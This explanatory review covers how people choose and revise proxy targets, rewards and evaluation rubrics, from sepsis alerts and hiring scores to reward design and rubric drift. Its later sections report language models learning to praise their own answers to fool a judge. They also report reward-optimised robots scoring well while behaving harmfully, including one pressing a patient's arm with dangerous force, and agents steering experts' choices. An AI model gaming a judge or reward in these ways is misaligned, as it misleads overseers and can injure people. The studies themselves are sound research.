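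The first alert detected signs that sepsis might already be under way. A month after its launch, Guidi, Clark and colleagues surveyed staff within two hours of each alert (*Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response*, 2015). Only 39% of providers (doctors and advanced practice staff) and 48% of nurses thought the alert had given them new information. In more than half of cases, the clinical team already strongly suspected sepsis. Charts may have been a poor measure of what staff had noticed, since a doctor can suspect sepsis without writing it down.

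If staff already know about the cases an alert detects, the obvious fix seems to be predicting sepsis earlier. The next version, which Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) describe, used machine learning to predict severe sepsis and septic shock before they developed, with an AUROC of 0.88. Hospital staff already receive dozens of electronic alerts a day and ignore many of them, so the team chose a threshold that would produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. At that threshold, the model caught 26% of cases, and 29% of its alerts were correct.

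The researchers first ran the model silently for about six months, showing its predictions to no one, and then sent alerts for eight months. The median alert came almost five and a half hours before the onset of severe sepsis or shock. Staff ordered somewhat more blood tests and gave more fluids than in the silent period, but they did not start antibiotics more often. Among flagged patients, 9.8% died within 30 days in the silent period and 9.4% in the alert period, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

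*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract, gives preliminary results from a survey about the new alert.

Compared with the results Guidi and colleagues reported, the abstract's figures suggest that providers liked the second system less than the first, while nurses found the two about equally helpful.

| | Providers, first alert | Providers, second alert | Nurses, first alert | Nurses, second alert |
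|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the alert helpful | 33% | 13% | 40% | 40% |
| Said it changed the patient's care | 44% | 6% | 56% | 28% |

The comparison is rough because the second survey took place five months after launch instead of one, and staff had six hours to answer instead of two. Only 30 providers answered again after 48 hours, and 33% of them found the alert helpful.

Giannini and colleagues suspect that the main problem was still that the model added little to what clinical teams were already predicting. But in their data, only 27% of flagged patients had recent orders for tests or antibiotics that suggested someone suspected sepsis. Among the rest, the median time to intensive care transfer fell from 24 hours to 8 after the alerts began. The researchers compared two periods without adjusting for other differences, but the alerts may well have helped with patients nobody was worried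 about.

Another possible explanation is that the second alert often came too early for staff to act on it. Many patients looked well when it arrived, and the hospitals had not specified what staff should do beyond examining them. The first alert had often come too late to give staff new information.

The right lead time is hard to define even in principle. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues asked clinicians to review descriptions of sepsis cases. The clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time given by a standard definition. A model that predicts this onset accurately could therefore prompt treatment too late. The Pennsylvania team used a different definition, so the seven-hour gap may not apply there. But its label also recorded when the illness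 met certain criteria, not when a doctor would have wanted to act.

Giannini and colleagues propose changing the target to general deterioration, which might include transfer to intensive care or death, and withholding alerts about patients who staff already suspect are getting worse. Redundancy remains a common complaint about such tools. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 67 of 80 trainee doctors found a sepsis alert or its companion advice tool unhelpful. Of the 67, 68.7% said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders, and 74.6% said it often went off for patients who were clearly not septic.

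### Recruiters and managers dispute a hiring score

Experts can object to a model even when it offers new information. Sivaraman and colleagues summarise a two-year field study of a team building a tool to screen job applicants. The developers initially wanted patterns in the data to take precedence over the opinions of human resources (HR) specialists. Their model relied on some highly predictive variables that the specialists had not considered important, which might have been a discovery. But the specialists reasoned that a model that ignored the qualities they wanted in future employees might repeat undesirable hiring patterns from the past. The developers added features that the specialists chose, but hiring managers still rarely followed the tool's suggestions because they could not see how its output should affect their decisions.

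van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, give a closer view of what happens after launch. They spent seven months observing a multinational consumer goods company that received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions. A vendor's software measured applicants' traits through games and compared them with the traits of top-performing employees, whom the company had identified from appraisal scores. Each applicant received a match percentage. The HR team began by rejecting people below a fixed threshold, so that it would treat everyone the same way.

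Recruiters soon started changing the threshold. For the management programme in Germany, which had many strong applicants, they set it at 85% or higher. They could not be so selective for a supply programme in Britain, because managers had places to fill and fewer people applied. Recruiters also made exceptions for candidates just below the threshold. An HR manager worried that this was unfair and asked the data scientists for thresholds that suited each programme but stayed the same throughout a recruitment cycle.

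Other objections concerned the target. A sales manager was furious that the software had ruled out an intern who had already done well in the job. Some managers feared that choosing people who resembled current top performers would make the workforce less diverse, and began to assess qualities the software did not measure.

The dispute peaked when the data scientists reported that human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the software worked, and the data science manager asked whether the human assessment worked. They could not settle this with the data, because match scores and assessors' verdicts are both predictions of how someone will perform, and the company would never observe the performance of the candidates it rejected.

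VU Amsterdam, the researchers' university, describes a recruiting project in which a complex matching algorithm failed because it did not fit how recruiters worked. A simpler tool that drew attention to overlooked candidates succeeded because it gave recruiters something they lacked without changing their routine.

### Which objections can a data scientist act on?

An expert's objection rarely comes in a form that a data scientist can program. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort feedback into two levels. Domain-level feedback is a general statement, such as a radiologist's advice about which region of an X-ray matters. Observation-level feedback concerns particular cases, such as the correct diagnosis for one scan. The data scientist can respond by changing any of three parts of the standard training problem:

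θ̂ = argmin over θ ∈ Θ of Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over all (x, y) in D

D is the dataset, L is the loss function, which penalises wrong predictions, and Θ is the set of models from which training selects the best, θ̂. Two levels of feedback and three kinds of update make six combinations.

The same feedback can lead to different updates. Suppose a public official says that a project proposal should be more likely to get funding if it serves more people. The data scientist could add or remove examples until the data reflect this rule, add a penalty to the loss function L for models that violate it, or restrict the set of candidate models Θ to those that obey it. Chen and colleagues found that researchers studying these techniques seldom ask non-technical experts for their views.

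Excluding patients already on vasopressors fits this scheme easily, because it changed D after domain-level feedback. The product manager's new time window also changes D, since it gives many cases a different label, but calling it a dataset update obscures that it changed the question. The formula has no term for the pharmacist's proposal to address insurers instead of clinicians. Chen and colleagues also set aside cases where experts say no model is appropriate, though they think teams should take such cases seriously.

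This helps explain why some revisions were much easier than others. With Tempo, an expert could change the population or the time window during a meeting, as long as enough data remained. A new use for the predictions depended on people who were not at the meeting, such as insurers who decide what to pay for or managers who fill vacancies.

Experts who cannot change a model may still change how they use it. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened reports of possible maltreatment using a risk score. The workers cared most about immediate danger to a child, but the score used administrative records to predict longer-term risk. The workers had little say in the score's design, so they guessed how it treated different kinds of cases, such as truancy. They relied on it for some kinds of cases and ignored it where it seemed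 to conflict with their priorities.

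## Does quick feedback on scores pull people toward targets that are easier to predict?

In the interviews and fieldwork, people who changed their targets were often also dealing with missing data, skeptical colleagues or hard performance cutoffs. Guo and colleagues removed most of these complications in a controlled experiment. They gave 48 students software that trained models almost instantly and varied what it showed about the possible targets.

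### Fifty-five ways to define a struggling student

The participants were science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance was dropping and offer them tutoring.

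Each task came with ten yes-or-no survey answers that could serve as a proxy target. For the mental health task, these ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing. A participant could use one answer or join two with "or", so a student counted as a case if either answer was yes. This gave 55 candidate targets, made up of ten single answers and 45 pairs.

The software measured each model by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. The researchers asked participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance, but did not say which mattered more. Some participants also saw an estimate of relevance. The software used a language model to turn the wording of the target and the purpose into two lists of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. The researchers told participants to trust their own judgement over this estimate.

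There were four versions of the interface:

- With no recommendations, participants built targets by hand and saw the sensitivity of each.
- The relevance-first version listed all 55 targets by estimated relevance, and participants clicked on a target to see its sensitivity.
- The performance-first version listed the targets by sensitivity and gave no estimate of relevance.
- The Pareto version displayed both numbers and put the targets with the best trade-offs at the top.

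A target is on the Pareto front if no other target beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Suppose that worry about mental health scores 0.7 for relevance and 0.60 for sensitivity, hopelessness in class scores 0.5 and 0.70, and difficulty focusing scores 0.4 and 0.65. Hopelessness beats difficulty focusing on both measures, so anyone who cares only about these two measures can rule out difficulty focusing. Worry and hopelessness are both on the front because each beats the other on one measure. The choice between them depends on how much sensitivity a person would give up for relevance, which the Pareto front doesn't determine.

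Each participant did both tasks, using a different interface for each, so 24 people used each version. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and interfaces.

### Different choices, equally satisfied users

People given no recommendations or the performance-first list chose targets that the model predicted better but that fitted the purpose less well. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The last column replaces the software's relevance estimate with one based on the participants' judgements.

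| Interfaces compared | Sensitivity higher by | Estimated relevance lower by | Relevance as judged by participants lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations, against Pareto | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| No recommendations, against relevance first | no figure given | 1.14 | no figure given |
| Performance first, against Pareto | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Performance first, against relevance first | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

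The researchers reported no significant difference between giving people the performance-first list and giving them no recommendations. People seem to have moved toward predictable targets even without a list that encouraged them to.

The researchers also traced which targets people examined. On average, people without recommendations began with highly relevant targets and gradually moved toward ones with higher sensitivity. Those using the relevance-first list moved in the same direction but stopped sooner, as if they were treating the estimate as a minimum. Those using the performance-first list looked for more relevant targets but stayed among high-scoring ones.

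People's ratings of their own choices showed none of this. All four groups rated their final targets moderately relevant on average and said they had weighed relevance and performance about equally. One participant who used the performance-first list described changing a choice after noticing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then thinking harder about why those targets might be relevant after all. If others did the same, it would explain why the ratings were so similar, since people who look for reasons only after seeing a high score will probably find some.

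The Pareto interface was the most popular, with 18 of its 24 users preferring it to the other version they tried. Pareto users examined an average of 8.5 different targets, compared with 14.8 for people without recommendations. Four of the 24 people who worked without recommendations preferred that version, although some participants said working without them gave more control.

### How much of this is due to the score?

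Guo and colleagues suggest that fast feedback encourages people to chase performance, and that people who had to wait longer for each result might stay with the most relevant targets. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because all four interfaces trained models quickly and showed sensitivity figures. The experiment instead varied the order of the list and whether people saw a number for relevance. A direct test would make some participants wait for their results, or have them choose a target before seeing any.

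The path that unguided users took is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even aimless exploration would have looked like a move toward performance. Someone who starts with the most relevant target can only move to less relevant ones, and the researchers had selected the survey answers so that less relevant targets tended to score higher. The final choices are more informative because users could have returned to their first target.

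Another problem is that the researchers used the same estimate of relevance to help participants and to grade their choices. People who followed the number on the screen would have looked less biased, whether or not the number was right. The estimate agreed with student raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, which was only moderately well. Text similarity can also miss causal links. For example, a student who rarely visits friends may have poor mental health, though the phrase "rarely visits friends" has little in common with "mental health".

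The last column of the table is based on participants' own judgements of relevance. Before each task, they compared 30 random pairs of targets and said which was more relevant, and the researchers combined these judgements into a score for every target. By this measure, the gaps are smaller. People with the performance-first list still chose significantly less relevant targets than those who saw a relevance estimate. For people without recommendations, the gap with the Pareto group was not quite significant (p = 0.066), and the researchers report no significant gap with the relevance-first group. The evidence that a list sorted by performance leads to less relevant choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that people drift toward such choices without recommendations.

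The trade-off was partly artificial. For the academic task, the researchers reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the answer that the model predicted worst. This was a sensible way to create a hard choice, but the experiment cannot show how often real projects face one. In some datasets, the most relevant target may also be the easiest to predict.

The participants also may not have been biased at all, since nobody had told them how much relevance a gain in sensitivity was worth. Preferring sensitivity can be reasonable. For example, a reliable sepsis warning six hours ahead can be more useful than an unreliable one twelve hours ahead. But finding 77 of every 100 frequent hand-washers does not mean finding 77 of every 100 students who need therapy. Joining two answers with "or" also makes cases more common, which can raise sensitivity even if the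 model has learned nothing more about the students.

The students knew something about university life but had no professional responsibility for the results. Guo and colleagues expect that experts might pay less attention to scores because they know better what makes a model useful. The experts who tried Tempo did this when they went back to predicting returns to browser tabs, even though the AUROC was higher for websites. But they were discussing the model with colleagues and knew what the product needed.

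### Experts who tune a reward by trial and error

Reinforcement learning offers a comparison with more experienced people. A program called an agent tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number assigned after each action by a rule called the reward function. Like a proxy target, the reward function stands in for what people want. A function that rewards only final success may be accurate but hard to learn from, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called shaping. They train an agent, see how well it does, and revise the rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

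The researchers then gave 30 people an hour to train an agent for a simple game. All of them had training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

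The rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1 describe this goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from them. Yet 97% of participants used shaping. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, and 53% submitted one that misdescribed the task. In at least one layout of the grid, maximizing that reward was not the best way to avoid hunger.

One participant chose rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent with these rewards earns 0.5 per step by standing at the water, hungry but not thirsty. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food could be three to nine steps from the water. The trip is worth making at three steps, but at nine the agent has only about a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again, so it can earn more by staying at the water and never eating.

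Booth and colleagues think such errors arose mainly because participants rated each state on its own, without working out how much reward an agent could accumulate over many steps. That is a misunderstanding of rewards rather than a pursuit of high scores, and the study had no comparison group that designed rewards without feedback. But the feedback may have been too limited for participants to notice the error. The software picked a new layout for every agent, and a third of the 12 layouts put food and water in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained only the required three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

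Trial and error also led people to abandon good reward functions. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen (68%) had already tried a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded function produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 games, while the submitted one produced 1,031 with the same algorithm.

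The researchers call this overfitting, because the participants had fitted their rewards to particular algorithms and settings. Overfitting is a problem when someone reuses the reward elsewhere, but it was not necessarily a mistake in the contest, because the researchers had promised to judge each reward together with the participant's own algorithm. In a separate simulation, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed how heavily the agents weighted future rewards and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07).

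*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences among different patterns of behaviour. The measure is an aid similar to the relevance estimate and has a similar weakness, because it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences are not their actual ones.

### When software runs the loop

Language models can now write a reward function, read the training results and revise the function without human help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one such method, Eureka, being used to train a simulated robot to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and the software trained an agent on each. The best agent succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best function and gave the language model details of the training so it could write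 an improved version. Functions produced this way typically far outperform those written by people.

But high scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether they completed the task and whether they did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated strongly with benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. One robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

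There were only two raters, and they could not see forces on video, which probably explains some of the weak correlations. The benchmark was also faulty before any language model used it. Simple scripts that the researchers wrote to make a humanoid hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much reward as the trained agents. Automated revision makes these faults more serious, because the software can try many reward functions without anyone watching what the robot does.

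For predictive models, the evidence on faster feedback is less direct. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents make speculative ideas take so little effort to test that researchers will change what they try. The experiments it cites measured how fast people worked in programming and customer support, not which research questions they chose. In an analysis of coding-agent sessions, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Success meant that people accomplished what they had set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests, so building a model that accurately predicts the wrong target could count as a success.

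An agent may also choose a poor target before anyone sees a score. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code for predictions in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child welfare task, hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But past investigations changed some of the recorded outcomes.

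Suppose that 100 children have similar records. Agencies investigated 60 of them, and 6 of those had a new report. Of the 40 they did not investigate, 16 had a new report. A model trained on all 100 children predicts a risk of 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without investigation is 40%, which a model could learn by training only on the 40 uninvestigated children. An ordinary test on past records would use the same mix of investigated and uninvestigated children, so it would favour the model trained on all 100, even though that model understates the risk without investigation.

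Without guidance, six older language models never wrote suitable code for the child welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote suitable code in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Their rate was higher on the employment task, at 78%, possibly because the dataset is well known from research on this problem. In the child welfare task, 57% of the newer models' responses included a note that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of these responses also included an explicit statement that the code predicted something else, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

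A plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions fixed nearly all of these errors. With it, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. The errors cannot have come from chasing scores, because the researchers did not run the code. The language models had mostly used the outcome in the data as the one to predict.

People may not correct an agent that makes such a choice. Zhang and Coston cite *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls* (2026), a randomised study at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Expert analysts in the study worked with AI agents instructed to favour particular options, and 92% of the time they chose the outcome measure their agent favoured. The researchers assigned the agents' preferences at random, so the analysts' own expertise cannot explain why they agreed so often. An agent's recommendation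 is a different influence from a score, but the result gives reason to doubt that experts would resist performance bias much better than students did.

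## Can people state their criteria before they have seen the model's outputs?

A team can score a predictive model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. When a language model drafts a reply to a customer or summarises a call to a doctor, there is usually no recorded answer to compare the output with, so someone has to decide what a good output looks like. Developers often write down criteria, such as "contains no personal information", and turn each one into a check that an output passes or fails.

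Some checks are ordinary code, which works well for counting words or finding links. For qualities that are hard to check with code, such as an encouraging tone, developers give the criterion and the output to a second language model, the judge, and ask for a verdict. Researchers call a set of explicit criteria a rubric, a term that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to educational measurement.

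Automatic checks let a team grade thousands of outputs, but someone has to choose the criteria first. The experts who tried Tempo worked out what they wanted from a predictive model partly by looking at a bad one. Developers who grade text seem to work out their criteria in much the same way.

### Building checks from a developer's grades

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks and test whether the checks match their own judgement. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a judge. While this runs, the developer marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the developer's marks.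 Developers can also grade at least five outputs before they choose any criteria.

At the end, a report card gives two figures for the whole set of checks. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that do. The researchers combine them into one measure of alignment:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

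In a test on 100 product descriptions, four EvalGen checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. A fully automatic system used nine checks and caught 49% of the bad descriptions at the same false failure rate. This suggests that human help with the criteria is worthwhile, although the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the descriptions.

These measures treat the human grades as correct. If a developer's standards change while grading, the alignment score will change too, even if the checks and the outputs stay the same.

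### Nine developers change their standards

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine developers of language-model products use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers supplied the task, in which a model extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it in the same five participants, who wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

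Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the entity Nike, and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

Grading before choosing criteria did not prevent drift. Some people who started that way refined their criteria as they graded more, and even went back to change earlier grades. One participant instead twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier ones, not because the output seemed bad. A person's grades can therefore stay consistent even when their criteria have changed.

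Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. Nine short sessions are thin evidence for such a general claim. Participants were also grading somebody else's task, with no customers to satisfy, so they had little reason to arrive with firm views. But they could not add a criterion while grading without starting a new round, which may have hidden some drift in their criteria. The researchers doubt that more time would have produced a final set of criteria, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a working product keeps generating new outputs.

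### The same problem in labelling data

People who label training data have a similar difficulty. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for how a person's idea of a category, such as spam or travel-related web pages, changes as they label examples. Early labels may then follow a different rule from later ones, and a model trained on all of them learns from a mixture.

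The researchers ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, and proposed a remedy called structured labelling. It lets people sort examples into groups as they work, which makes earlier decisions easier to recall and revise. People labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling.

Spam emails show a labeller what the category contains. A model's outputs also show people what the model can do, and this can change what they ask of it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes students who trained a program to turn gestures into music. Some of them adjusted their goals to match what the program seemed able to learn. A professional cellist who used the same software learned that their own bowing was less precise than expected. Similarly, someone who relaxes a rule from "all proper nouns" to "most" could have learned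 something about the task or accepted a limit of the model.

### What a new criterion does to the score

Suppose a shop is testing a chatbot that answers customers. A reply passes if it answers the question in under 100 words, and 8 of the first 10 replies pass. The grader notices that the tenth reply promises a refund the shop does not offer, and adds a criterion that replies must promise only what shop policy allows. The team then rewrites the chatbot's prompt and grades ten new replies against the longer list, and 7 pass.

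The pass rate has fallen from 80% with the old prompt to 70% with the new one, but the grader judged the first ten replies on a shorter list of criteria. When the grader rereads those replies, three of the eight that passed turn out to contain promises the shop would not keep, so only 5 of the 10 meet the full list. On the same criteria, the pass rate has risen from 50% to 70%, though with so few replies the increase could be luck.

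Loosening a criterion can instead increase the pass rate without any change in the replies, for example if the team raised the word limit to 150. A team can quickly rerun an automatic check on old outputs, but regrading them by hand takes time. Neither is possible if the team has deleted those outputs.

### What experts can say in advance

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three prompts, such as a request for breakfast advice or for a hint on an algebra problem, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each prompt, written by different language models, and refined or added to their criteria.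 Five language models went through the same two stages.

The experts stated many criteria in advance. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar in a breakfast cereal and minimum amounts of protein, none of which the prompt mentioned. After reading the answers, they wrote many more criteria about presentation. The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model on selected themes. The "after" figures include only new or changed criteria.

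| Theme | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

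The dietitians may still have cared about follow-up questions, since a criterion they left unchanged counts only as "before". But none of them had thought to ask for clear language until they saw answers that lacked it or used it well.

Experts and lay users often added criteria because something in an answer was wrong or missing. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The language models mostly turned features of the answers into requirements, including features that an expert disliked. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast foods raise blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term.

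The three groups' criteria became more alike after everyone had read the same answers. One answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then made it a rule to give that verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, which here means that the criteria fit a few answers too closely. A rule borrowed from a good answer may well be useful, but someone who had read three other answers might have borrowed a different rule.

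The study had no comparison group that revised its criteria without seeing any answers. The researchers also asked participants to refine or add to their lists, so some changes may have come from that request, or from having another 15 minutes to think about each prompt.

### When several people have to agree

Criteria often come from a group. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in a team, and found that one person or role usually had the final say. One interviewee described colleagues who had kept only the requirements they thought the model could handle, which left out much of what the experts knew. This resembles choosing a proxy target because it is easy to predict.

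The researchers then built MultEval, software in which team members test a change to a criterion privately, propose it with examples, and comment or vote on each other's proposals. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal. Four university teaching experts tried it on 26 answers to questions from instructors. They spent 10 minutes writing criteria alone and 30 minutes working together.

The group began by comparing lists and agreeing on a vocabulary. One member estimated that they produced seven criteria together and that each would have produced only two or three alone. They rarely disagreed, mostly about wording and format, and were unsure whether changing the wording would affect the judge.

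They had more trouble deciding who should have authority. The software gave an administrator the final say on what counted as a good answer, but at first they did not want one because, as one member put it, "we're all equal". They later gave the job to that same member, who regarded it as clerical and accepted proposals without reviewing them.

Chiang and colleagues consider this a best case because the four members shared a profession and an institution. The session was also too short for the group to revise its criteria many times in response to results. Members said they would have argued more if a criterion had produced unintended behaviour or conflicted with their experience, so a longer trial might have gone less smoothly.

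MultEval is also meant to label the reason for a disagreement, such as whether people understand a word differently or want different outcomes. Even the researchers found this difficult. Two of them independently labelled 40 proposed changes invented by a language model. Their agreement was moderate for differences of meaning and goals (0.48 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but near zero for differences in information, in taste, and in how people expected a criterion to work. They reached a shared set of labels only by discussing the cases.

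### Discovery, invention or inconsistency?

It is hard to tell why people change their criteria after seeing a model's outputs. They may have discovered a preference they already had, formed a new one, or graded inconsistently. If they discovered an existing preference, the team should keep the new criterion and regrade its old outputs. If the outputs created the preference, the team should first check that the criterion still serves the system's purpose. If the grading was inconsistent, the team needs clearer instructions or more graders rather than a new criterion.

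The dietitian's objection to the paleo diet looks like the discovery of another case of a principle they already held, since they also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. The model's answer probably just drew their attention to it. The switch from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks more like a preference created by the outputs, because the new standard seems to be based on what the model usually did.

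Blind regrading could test these guesses. A few weeks after the first session, participants would grade the same outputs again in a new order, without seeing their earlier grades, so that they couldn't try to match them. If participants had just graded inconsistently, grades would change in both directions and fit the revised criterion no better than the original one. If their standards had really changed, the new grades would fit the revised criterion better.

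Regrading alone would not show whether people already had a preference or formed it while grading, since a new preference can be just as stable as an old one. Researchers would also have to vary which outputs people see first. Half the participants might start with outputs where almost all the entities are proper nouns, and half with outputs where a third are not. Everyone would then grade the same mixed set. If the first group required all entities to be proper nouns and the second required only most, the early outputs must have shaped their standards. If both groups settled on the same rule, they more likely had it before they saw any outputs.

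Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues ran such a test. Their studies are good evidence that people revise their criteria after seeing outputs, but they don't establish why.

### Software that revises its own criteria

Developers also use rubrics to train language models. A judge scores each response against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model may learn to score well on a fixed rubric in ways the rubric's writers did not foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which often fooled the judge.

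OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the software collects eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria, each with a weight. The software then removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the rubric before the next training step.

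A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria for undesirable features have negative weights. In one of the researchers' examples, a rubric gives 9 points for explaining that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. A response that explains this but also includes unnecessary chemistry still scores 9/9. If the software added a 3-point criterion for staying relevant, the same response would score 9/12, or 0.75.

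This method deliberately builds in criteria drift by requiring every new criterion to come from one of the responses and forbidding the language model to rely on its own knowledge. To keep results comparable, Rezaei and colleagues tested all their models on separate prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. Adding the new criteria to the human-written training rubrics raised the average score on general prompts from 61.0 to 63.2. It also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer responses may account for much of the gain.

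The researchers also give a mathematical argument for the method. They assume that each prompt has a fixed set of true criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. The error in a training step is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Adding a true criterion to the rubric lowers this limit. But the argument provides no way to recognise a true criterion, and the EvalGen study gives some reason to doubt that a fixed set always exists.

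In OnlineRubrics, people still write the original rubrics, the test rubrics and the instructions for finding new criteria, but they do not approve each addition. Some other systems also retrain the model that writes or applies the criteria. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the criteria and the trained model together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. A fixed test written by people gives some protection, but only against faults its writers thought to include.

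Some scientific agents revise the objective of a search in a similar way. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system with two loops. The inner loop looks for designs, such as antibiotic molecules, that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, language models analyse the results, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring functions. If the highest-scoring molecules were almost impossible to manufacture, the outer loop could add an objective for ease of synthesis. Scientists still choose the overall aim, and they need to compare old and new molecules on the same objectives or in the laboratory.

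## How have companies changed what they optimise after a metric misled them?

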